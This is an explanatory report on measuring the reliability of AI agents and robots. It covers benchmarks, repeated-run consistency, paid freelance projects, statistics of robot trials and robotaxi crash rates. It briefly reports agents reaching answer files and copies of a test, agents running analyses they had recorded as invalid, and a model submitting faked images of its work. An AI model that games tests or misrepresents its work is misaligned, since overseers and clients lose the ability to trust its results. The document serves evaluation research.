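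OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later and emphasised cost in its launch. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the company reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI noted that Fable's result excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over.

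A fallback model is part of the scaffold. When Fable's safeguards block a request, a different Claude model can answer instead, and testers have to decide whether to count that answer as Fable's. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that an earlier Fable, Fable 5, scored 93.18% with the fallback on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 55.56% when the tester, Vals AI, counted refusals as failures. Across all of Vals AI's tests, the difference was only about 0.2 points. The higher score is fair for customers who turn the fallback on, while the lower one shows how Fable 5 would perform for a scientist without it.

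Developers charge by the token, a small unit of text, and these prices can also mislead. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, asked both models for the same drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. The newer model's drawing cost less at High effort (11.55 cents, compared with 18.37) but more at Max (88.71 cents, compared with 63.21). One drawing is a tiny test, but it shows that a model with a lower price per token can cost more for the same task.

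Outside tests support the main claims of both launches. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second. It also ranked Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science, the test of scientific research tasks where OpenAI had announced a record.

Some recent gains are also too large for luck to explain. Vellum, an AI software company, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on the same science test, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points. Picking the highest-scoring of 27 equally capable versions would add 7 to 9 points, compared with the 28-point gain Vellum reports.

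The number of attempts behind a score is easy to state. When Fable 5 came out in June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gave its score on Mercor's own programming test as 65.5% pass@1, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. Pass@1 means the model got no credit for second tries, and the 20-point lead was much larger than the margin of error.

### When the best of many attempts is the product

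Developers have a strong defence of best-of-n for tasks with a reliable verifier. Suppose an agent solves a type of programming problem only 5% of the time, and each attempt costs $2, including an error-free check. The customer can let the agent try until a solution passes, which takes 20 attempts and $40 on average. If a programmer would charge $500, the agent is an excellent product, and its 95% failure rate matters only because failed attempts add to the price. A developer that reports the success rate after many attempts, along with the cost, then describes what the customer will get.

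Mathematics is the clearest case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it in a language that lets a computer check every step. Like all the machine-checked proofs of 2026, it stands however many drafts failed before the checker accepted it, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. Failed attempts do matter for other questions, such as what the proof cost and whether the model is likely to prove the next theorem.

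The defence weakens quickly if the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program but also 5% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the agent with a 5% success rate writes 50 correct programs, which all pass, and 950 wrong ones, of which about 48 pass. Nearly half of the programs that pass are wrong, and making more attempts doesn't change that share.

Many tasks have no automatic check. ARC Prize suggested that o3 used another model to judge its lines of reasoning, and warned that such a judge could go wrong on unfamiliar problems. The customer often has to check a legal memo or a holiday plan, and would have to read all 20 versions to find the best one. Progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to work like this. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but limited that judgement to verifiable tasks.

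Best-of-n doesn't help when the first attempt has consequences. An AI booking agent can draft 20 itineraries and discard 19, but it can't undo a non-refundable booking. Its customers need to know the success rate on a single attempt, using the version and settings on sale.

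## Controlled tests of agents: repeated runs and paid projects

In a controlled test, researchers fix the tasks and the definition of success beforehand and count every attempt. Some run each task several times to find out whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Others give agents jobs that customers have already paid people to do. In 2026, agents are still erratic in repeated runs, while the best score on one test of paid jobs rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

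### Five runs of every task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of the two sets of tasks they used, GAIA, has 165 questions that people find fairly easy but that take several steps, such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. The agent's answer has to match the correct one.

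The other set, tau-bench, imitates an airline's customer service desk. A simulated customer makes a request, such as for an earlier flight, and the agent must follow the airline's rules while looking up and changing bookings in a database. The agent succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26.

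Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The team then measured the four aspects of reliability it had borrowed from aviation and nuclear power:

- For consistency, they compared the five runs.
- For robustness, they reworded each request in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. In separate tests they renamed database fields, changed date formats and made tools fail at random.
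- For predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100.
- For safety, they had an AI model read the record of each run and look for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check.

An overall reliability score averages the first three. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous mistake.

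For outcome consistency, the team averages the measure introduced earlier, (2p − 1)², over all tasks. With five runs, a task can get only three scores:

| Successes in five runs | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks, always fails on a quarter and succeeds four times out of five on the rest would score 0.84. Consistent failure counts as much as consistent success, so this score means little without the success rate.

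An early preprint of the study contained a mistake in this formula. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page with the current results, the old version gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, even four successes out of five. This made agents look less consistent than they were. The corrected formula gives scores that are slightly too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but five runs will often lean one way by chance, so its average score would be 0.2.

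### What improved and what did not

The tracker's leaderboard shows how much the 15 agents differ. The most accurate one has a success rate of 80.0%.

| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Share of accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
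| Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Recent models, particularly Anthropic's, are much better calibrated than older ones, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matches their success rate. The newest models also break fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation on tau-bench, while serious violations still occur but have become rare.

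Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident about the tasks it got right than about those it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the most accurate agent barely exceeds it. An agent like this might correctly estimate that 80 of its 100 bookings are right, but it can't tell the customer which 20 to check. Discrimination has generally improved on tau-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

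Consistency has also improved little. Small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model can do a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. Across runs, agents tended to use the same kinds of actions in different orders, and the cost of a run varied widely.

Most agents coped well with changed formats and broken tools, but some lost a fifth or more of their accuracy when a request was reworded. The broken-tool result is weaker evidence than it seems, because few of the failures reached the agents. The software made 20% of tool calls fail, but the published code then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. About one in ten of these calls still fails after all three retries, so the agent sees an error in roughly 2% of its calls.

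Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents' accuracy rose rapidly over two years while their reliability improved only slightly. The improvement in reliability was moderate on tau-bench and hardly visible on GAIA, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The team lists several limits. The two sets of tasks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team tested each agent with only one scaffold per set. The safety results depend on an AI judge, and other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. Where a model allowed it, the team switched off the randomness in its word choice, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

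Controlled tests can also give agents unintended help. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA set-up, it found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that some had gone directly to websites hosting copies of the test. The team blocked access to both for the final version. It also fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task that used a certain type of spreadsheet.

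### Vague requests and changing desktops

An agent that operates a computer through the screen, as a person would, can fail in more ways. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested such agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The agent mentioned earlier, with a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%, used OpenAI's GPT-5.

The agent always solved about 36% of the tasks and never solved about 22%. In a separate experiment with three runs per task, its average success rate was 58%, which implies that it succeeded about half the time on the remaining 42%. A company could film a success on any of those tasks after a few takes, and the film would look the same as one of a task that the agent always completes.

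To find the causes of the unreliability, the researchers first removed the randomness in how three smaller models choose words. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Even then, the models did not behave identically from run to run. Randomness in the model is therefore only part of the problem, and some of it may help an agent recover when something goes wrong.

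With three stronger models, they changed the surroundings or the request. This table gives the share of tasks that each model solved three times out of three:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer request | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries after being told of a failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
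| Up to five retries with an explanation of what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

The drop after cosmetic changes was statistically significant only for Claude. Clearer requests helped all three models. The researchers wrote these requests by checking each task's grading program and stating what it would accept, without explaining how to do the task. In some of the original failures, therefore, the model had read a vague request reasonably, but not in the way the grading program required.

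Clearer requests made the agents more successful, but it is less certain that the agents became more consistent. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and the share of tasks it solved every time rose slightly more. The gap between the two measures, which reflects tasks with mixed results, shrank only from 12.2 to 10.5 percentage points. It also shrank for Claude, from 9.0 to 5.8 points, but grew for Kimi.

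The researchers also gave each agent plans based on its own earlier successes and failures. After two rounds, GPT-5 solved 65.1% of the clarified tasks every time, up from 57.6%. Claude did slightly worse than without a plan.

A launch presenter knows exactly what the system should do and can word the request accordingly, while ordinary users often leave out details that seem obvious to them. Explaining what went wrong and asking again worked best in this experiment, but users can recover this way only if they notice the mistake before the agent does something irreversible.

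### Knowing when to stop

Newer models show the same gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, three attempts at each of 97 tasks in industrial quality control. Depending on the model, agents completed 23% to 37% of the tasks at least once and 10% to 29% all three times.

The test is about a decision engineers often face. Before analysing a factory's measurements, an engineer checks whether the gauge is accurate enough. If it isn't, any later analysis is worthless, and the engineer should stop or take another route. The researchers made pairs of tasks that reach the same point with different data, so that the agent should continue in one and not in the other.

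The agents made the right decision 92% of the time when the data allowed them to continue, but only 19% of the time when it didn't. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly recorded that the check had failed and then ran the forbidden analysis anyway.

The 19% comes from a strict rule that counts computing a forbidden result as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Peng and colleagues therefore had quality-control experts read a sample of the reports. The experts found that the agents acted on invalid evidence in an estimated 47% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course (margin of error 31% to 61%). This failure rate is much lower than the headline figure suggests, but still serious for reports that a factory might act on.

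The request may again be part of the cause, since the standard instructions did not mention that stopping could be correct. When the researchers added that information, GPT-6 Astra's correct decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, but its correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on decisions to stop. Three OpenAI models did far better on a small set of genetics tasks whose instructions stated the consequences of a failed check, correctly deciding to stop in 62 of 72 cases. Those tasks also differed in other ways, so the instructions may not fully explain the better results.

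Viewers would see this weakness only if a film showed the agent handling data that should make it stop, rather than going smoothly from raw data to a finished report.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents need separate tests of reliability because two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. They accept that a perfect agent wouldn't need such tests, since an agent that never fails is automatically consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from that point.

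Their consistency formula shows how accurate an agent must be for the objection to hold. If an agent's average success rate, a, is at least 50%, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², the score it gets when it has the same chance of success on every task. At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 95% it must be at least 0.81, and at 99% at least 0.96. High accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency only when failures are rare.

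The figures on Princeton University's tracker support the objection more than the phrase "small improvements" suggests. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The improvement in reliability also looks small partly because even the least accurate agent, with a success rate of 16.7%, scores 0.69, since it fails consistently and loses little when conditions change. The best agent's score of 0.87 covers 58% of the distance between 0.69 and a perfect score. In accuracy, the same agent covers a somewhat larger 70% of the distance between the least accurate agent and a perfect score.

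Some of that correlation is automatic, because an agent that always reports high confidence will seem better at judging its own work when it succeeds more often, even if its judgement is no better. The correlation with accuracy is much weaker for outcome consistency (0.43) and discrimination (0.53), and with only 15 agents, the 0.43 could be due to chance.

Agents with similar success rates also differ in ways that would matter to a customer. Two on the leaderboard have success rates of 50.3% and 52.8%. The first succeeds almost as often when wording, formats or tools change, scoring 0.99 for robustness compared with the second's 0.85. But the second is more likely to get the same result twice, scoring 0.73 for outcome consistency compared with the first's 0.55.

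The quality-control test gave a similar result. The 13 models' overall scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.66, but under the standard instructions each correctly decided to stop only 10% to 25% of the time. The objection is therefore right that much of reliability rises with capability. It is weakest on an agent's ability to recognise which of its own jobs have gone wrong and act on it, which people depend on when they leave an agent to work unattended.

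### Projects that customers paid for

The tests described so far use tasks that researchers wrote or adapted. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used real freelance projects instead. They work mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data.

The researchers bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers on Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere, for a total of 240. The projects include architectural plans, video games, animations, logos and data analysis. Each consists of the client's brief, any files needed for the job and the work a professional delivered. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and together they were worth about $144,000.

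An agent receives the brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three people then independently compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job, with the majority deciding the result. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds because nearly all of the agents' work was unacceptable. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. As a safeguard, the researchers rechecked all the work that the evaluators had accepted.

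In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720, about 1.2% of the total value of the projects, so it mostly succeeded at cheaper jobs. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One typical failure was an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, writing and simple data graphics.

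By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on an update from the Center for AI Safety. The agents now had a better scaffold, in which a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back for changes. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the other models $50. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects. If it had failed all the rest, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the second-place model's 8.3%.

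In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for that model, gave these scores:

| Model | Projects completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

A score of 41.3% on 240 projects has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the lead over the other models, let alone the rise from 2.5%. Better scaffolds and larger budgets probably explain part of the rise since 2025, and customers benefit from those too if they can buy the same set-up.

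This progress makes a film of an agent completing freelance work more representative of how the agent performs. In October 2025, critics had a strong case for calling such films empty, because even the best agent failed 39 times out of 40 on this index, and a filmed success would have been very unrepresentative. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 was succeeding about two times in five, so a film of it finishing a project of this kind would show something that happens often. The critics were right about what customers could get at the time, but people who took the early films as a sign that agents would soon do such work were also proved right about a year later.

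The index leaves out jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, and covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It counts one result per project, so it can't show whether the agent would succeed at the same project again. Standards also vary between employers. Hong tested six models, including the two named in the title of *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

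A success rate of 41% can be very useful if a client can quickly tell good work from bad. AI models can't yet do this reliably. In the July update, AI judges credited GPT-5.5 with nearly three times as many successes as human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover the fakery only by opening the model itself.

The human evaluators in 2025 took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a piece of work. At that pace, a client who gave 100 similar projects to Fable 5.2 would spend about 19 hours finding the 41 or so acceptable results. That is less than half an hour per acceptable result, while professionals took a median of 11.5 hours to do a project. But the client would not have a professional's version to compare with, as the evaluators did, and would still need someone to do the other 59 or so projects.

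## Controlled tests of robots: counting trials

A laboratory can run a software agent thousands of times overnight, but someone usually has to reset the scene by hand after each attempt by a robot. *X2Real* (2026), which introduces a simulated test for robots, lists the work a real trial often involves: setting up the scene, resetting it, watching for danger and judging the result. Robotics papers have therefore often relied on a few dozen trials or fewer, so a difference between two robots in such a paper may be due to luck. Since 2025, a few research groups have counted thousands of trials, and others have found ways to draw sound conclusions from fewer.

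### How a laboratory measures a robot

The current recommendations largely come from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024), which found that papers typically reported a success rate and little else. Many didn't define success, describe the starting positions or state the number of trials, and few analysed the numbers statistically or described the failures.

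Success can be harder to define than it seems. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them thought it had failed and one thought it had succeeded. The criterion "the robot poured the ice into the sink" would have to add that the cup must end up standing on the table to resolve their disagreement.

To turn a film of a robot folding a shirt into a measurement, a laboratory would do the following:

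1. Write down what counts as success before the first trial, and have someone other than the author of the criterion score the trials.
2. Choose a set of starting positions and recreate each one exactly, for example by laying a saved picture over the live camera image.
3. If it is comparing two control models, alternate between them in random order, without telling the evaluator which one is running.
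4. Score the steps of the task as well as the final result.
5. Record every failure and every intervention, and publish the counts along with the percentage.

The researchers' own trials show why it is worth testing models from the same starting positions. Two models for folding shirts had success rates of 72% and 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth, so a laboratory that gave one model more of the easy positions could have found a large difference that didn't exist. After the laboratory was reorganised, the first model failed all eight new trials, from positions where it had earlier succeeded 13 times out of 20. Because the positions were the same, the researchers could tell that something else in the room had changed.

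Scoring each step of a task showed where a robot went wrong. One model served a pancake in only 4 of 23 trials but flipped it every time, so its problem was getting the pancake onto the plate. In another test, two models had to put an energy bar on a tray and succeeded 13 and 14 times out of 20. In most of its seven failures, the first model didn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. Their developers would therefore have to fix different problems, even though the success rates are nearly the same.

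### Telling a 60% robot from a 70% robot

Suppose one robot succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%. A laboratory wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when two robots are equally good. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and p̄ is their average, each robot needs

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

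independent trials, which comes to about 356. With fewer trials, the laboratory will probably miss the difference and may even rank the robots the wrong way round:

| Trials of each robot | Chance that the worse robot scores higher | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 10% |
| 50 | 12% | 18% |
| 100 | 6% | 32% |
| 356 | 0.2% | 80% |

Published tests are usually near the top of this table. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number at 10 to 60 trials. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 89 that tested a real robot, 19 gave no number of trials. Among the 39 papers that gave a number for each task or condition, the most common was 10. An earlier pass of the survey overlooked 15 numbers and the survey may still have missed some,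 so the papers' reporting may be somewhat better than this.

A laboratory can run fewer trials by starting both robots from the same positions and comparing their results pair by pair. If the robots get different results from only 30% of the positions, about 234 pairs are enough to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of trials needed if the two robots' results are unrelated.

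### Toyota's 1,800 trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, is one of the studies that counted trials most carefully. A large behavior model is a robot control model trained on many tasks, in this case on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The team tested whether a model given this broad training and then trained on one particular task did better than a model trained on that task alone.

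The team ran 1,800 real trials with two-armed robots at tables, and more than 47,000 in simulation. They tested each model on each task and condition 50 times with real robots, or usually 200 times in simulation. The evaluators recreated one starting position at a time and ran every model from it in random order, without knowing which model was running. Other people then rechecked about 27% of the recorded real trials, including some from earlier rounds. In 2.3% of cases, they disagreed with the original verdict on whether the robot had succeeded.

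The changed conditions in the real trials were new objects, added clutter or a robot station that had supplied no training data for the task. In simulation, the team mainly changed the lighting, colours and camera positions. The table gives the number of tasks on which the broadly trained model had a clearly higher success rate, meaning that luck was an unlikely explanation:

| Tasks | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
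|---|---|---|
| In the broad training, real robot | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| In the broad training, simulation | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| New and simple, simulation | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New and complex, real robot | 2 of 5 | not tested |
| New and complex, simulation | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Both kinds of model did worse on most tasks when conditions changed, but in simulation the broadly trained model's performance usually dropped less on tasks included in its training. It also needed less data. When setting a real breakfast table, the model without broad training never succeeded, while the broadly trained model made more progress even when trained on only 15% of the task's demonstrations.

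The broadly trained model was clearly worse on one simulated task in each condition. In one of these tasks, turning a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 runs.

The study is much stronger evidence about which model is better than about how well either would work in a kitchen. The Toyota team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, where differences are easiest to see. It also tried out changed conditions informally and avoided those that made the robots fail from many starting positions. That is sensible in a comparison, but changes in a real kitchen aren't selected this way and could reduce success rates more.

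The comparison has two weaknesses. After the trials, the team found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team ran a smaller check in simulation, where the corrected model did about as well as the original in familiar conditions and better in changed ones. The statistics also don't account for luck in training, and a second model trained the same way might have done better or worse. Even so, the team needed larger samples than usual to see many of its effects, and it warned of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

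### Getting an answer from fewer trials

A laboratory doesn't know in advance how different two models are, so it may run 20 trials of each and add more if the results are unclear. Each additional test of the results increases the risk of mistaking chance variation for a real difference. If the laboratory applies an ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches, the risk of such a false alarm rises to about 14%.

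A sequential test allows for these repeated looks. Snyder and colleagues designed one in 2025 and applied it to two versions of a towel-folding model. One version had succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the other in 92% of 50. The test would have reached a decision after about 20 trials of each. In a harder case, a model put a carrot on a plate successfully 68% of the time, and 59% of the time when distracting objects were more common. The test reached no decision after 100 trials in each condition, and the researchers calculated that it might need 500.

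A later test, from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, also works with graded scores, which give credit for completing part of a task. It keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the test multiplies the total by

1 + w × (new model's score − old model's score)

where the scores run from 0 to 1, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen before the pair is run. With w at 0.5, a complete success by the new model alone multiplies the total by 1.5, and a complete success by the old model alone halves it. The laboratory declares the new model better if the total reaches 20, which at this weight takes at least eight wins. If the new model is no better, the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the laboratory looks.

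The researchers applied the tests to Toyota's real trials of five complex tasks, with up to 50 trials of each model per task. The table compares the graded test with the best test that counts only success or failure:

| Task | Trials of each model, success or failure | Trials of each model, graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Set up breakfast | 15 | 12 |
| Clear a counter | 23 | 16 |
| Clean up litter | undecided after 50 | 36 |
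| Cut an apple | undecided after 50 | 29 |
| Install a bicycle rotor | undecided after 50 | undecided after 50 |

Stopping early would have reduced the total from 500 trials to 376 if each trial was scored as success or failure, and to 286 with graded scores. Graded scores help most when both models nearly always fail, because the trials still show which one gets further. But they measure partial progress, so a robot that flips every pancake earns credit even if it drops most of them on the way to the plate. A developer can reasonably choose between models by graded score, but should tell buyers the success rate.

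Simulation can also reduce the number of real trials needed, if the laboratory measures the simulation's error. Suppose a robot succeeds from 60% of 50 starting positions, and a simulated copy succeeds from 70% of the same positions. The simulation overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points. If the simulated copy then succeeds from 66% of 1,000 further positions, the corrected estimate is 56%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) develops a method of this kind. According to Abuelsamen, it saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the real and simulated results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated.

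An uncorrected simulation can greatly overestimate or underestimate how often a robot succeeds. Abuelsamen cites a test in which the same model succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones.

### Comparisons across laboratories

The Toyota team tested its own models. In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues spread the testing over seven universities that use the same type of robot arm. An evaluator arranges any scene, thinks of a task and runs two unnamed models from matching starting positions. The evaluator scores each model's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains why. The researchers use these choices to rank the models, with a version of Chatbot Arena's method that adjusts for task difficulty.

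The researchers collected 612 such comparisons of seven models. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran every model on all the tasks, a total of 4,284 trials. With the same number of trials, the ranking from scattered evaluators matched this fuller test better than a conventional single-site evaluation did. Testing across varied scenes and tasks therefore seems to have helped more than tightly controlling a few.

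Abuelsamen criticises the study for reporting no confidence intervals. Snyder and colleagues later partly addressed this by applying their graded test to four of the models, and could tell all four apart with 95% confidence. However, buyers still can't learn from a ranking how often the best model succeeds.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026), a newer public comparison, takes the opposite approach and standardises the robots, lighting and scene resets. Outside teams can submit models over the internet, and a non-profit foundation runs the leaderboard without commercial funding. Each model gets ten trials on each of 18 real tasks. The 180 trials give a fairly precise average for those tasks, but five successes in ten on a single task are compatible with a true rate from 19% to 81%. Expert human operators also do the tasks by teleoperation, which shows what the hardware can do.

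### What laboratory trials leave out

These tests can measure how often a robot succeeds from a certain set of starting positions over hours or days. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), describes the goal as sustained, reliable work under changing conditions, and treats dependence on human help separately from success. In a laboratory, a person tidies up after each failure before the next trial, but a robot that drops a glass in a home may be unable to continue because the broken glass stays on the floor.

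Trials also end long before most wear would show. Abuelsamen proposes a protocol that compares two models on three tasks in 942 trials. At a minute each, the trials would take about 16 hours, or roughly eight per model. A household robot working two hours a day would run that long by its fourth day. Months of use can loosen joints, wear down grippers and shift cameras. Even a change of surroundings can badly affect a model, as the eight failures after the laboratory's reorganisation show.

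A claim that a robot works in unfamiliar homes has to be tested in many homes, just as a claim about new objects has to be tested on many objects. Abuelsamen calculates that measuring a success rate on new objects to within ten percentage points takes about 93 objects, but half of the papers that report how many they used had ten or fewer. Figure's test in 30 homes was an improvement on testing in a single laboratory, but 30 is still a small sample of the homes customers live in.

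Toyota's changed conditions included new objects and clutter, but not people getting in the way, such as a child reaching for the apple while the robot is slicing it. A success rate measured without people in the way can't show whether the robot would stop in time, and even a thousand trials without an accident are consistent with an accident rate as high as about 3 in 1,000.

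## Records and surveys of systems in use

Customers use a system far more times than a laboratory could test it, and on tasks that no tester chose. A fleet of driverless taxis that covers millions of miles a week regularly encounters events that a test might never include, such as another driver running a red light.

Records from the field are also messier than trials. A company may publish its failures without the number of uses, or the number of uses without the failures. A self-driving car company may have to report scratches that ordinary drivers never report. If employees quietly correct a system's mistakes, the record reflects their work as well as the system's performance.

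### Tesla's first 14 crashes

Tesla, whose 2016 film had shown a car driving itself along a prepared route, opened a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. It began with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor, an employee who could intervene if necessary. In about eight months, Tesla reported 14 crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

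Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, calculated a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles by dividing an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes. The mileage is extrapolated from about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November. In two of the five latest crashes, a car backed into something at 1 or 2 mph. Another involved a bus and a stationary Tesla, and in another a Tesla drove into a fixed object at 17 mph.

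Whether 14 is a lot depends on how often people crash, and estimates vary. Tesla reports that the average driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* adds one major collision every 699,000. Gioino also quotes an NHTSA estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles. Tesla's competitor Waymo gives a national rate of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found a rate of 3.48 for Austin in 2024, excluding freeways. IIHS is a research body funded by US insurers.

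| Human baseline | Miles per crash | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 as a multiple (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor collisions (Tesla) | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 (2.2 to 6.7) |
| Police-reported, Austin (Teoh and colleagues) | 287,000 | 2.8 | 5.0 (2.7 to 8.4) |
| Police-reported, national (Waymo) | 303,000 | 2.6 | 5.3 (2.9 to 8.9) |
| NHTSA estimate (Gioino) | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 (4.8 to 14.7) |
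| Major collisions (TechRadar) | 699,000 | 1.1 | 12.2 (6.7 to 20.5) |

The intervals are wide because they are based on only 14 crashes. A fleet that averages 7.7 crashes over this distance would have 14 or more about 2.5% of the time, and a fleet that averages 23.5 would have 14 or fewer about as often. The record is therefore compatible with any average between 7.7 and 23.5, and uncertainty about the mileage would widen that range.

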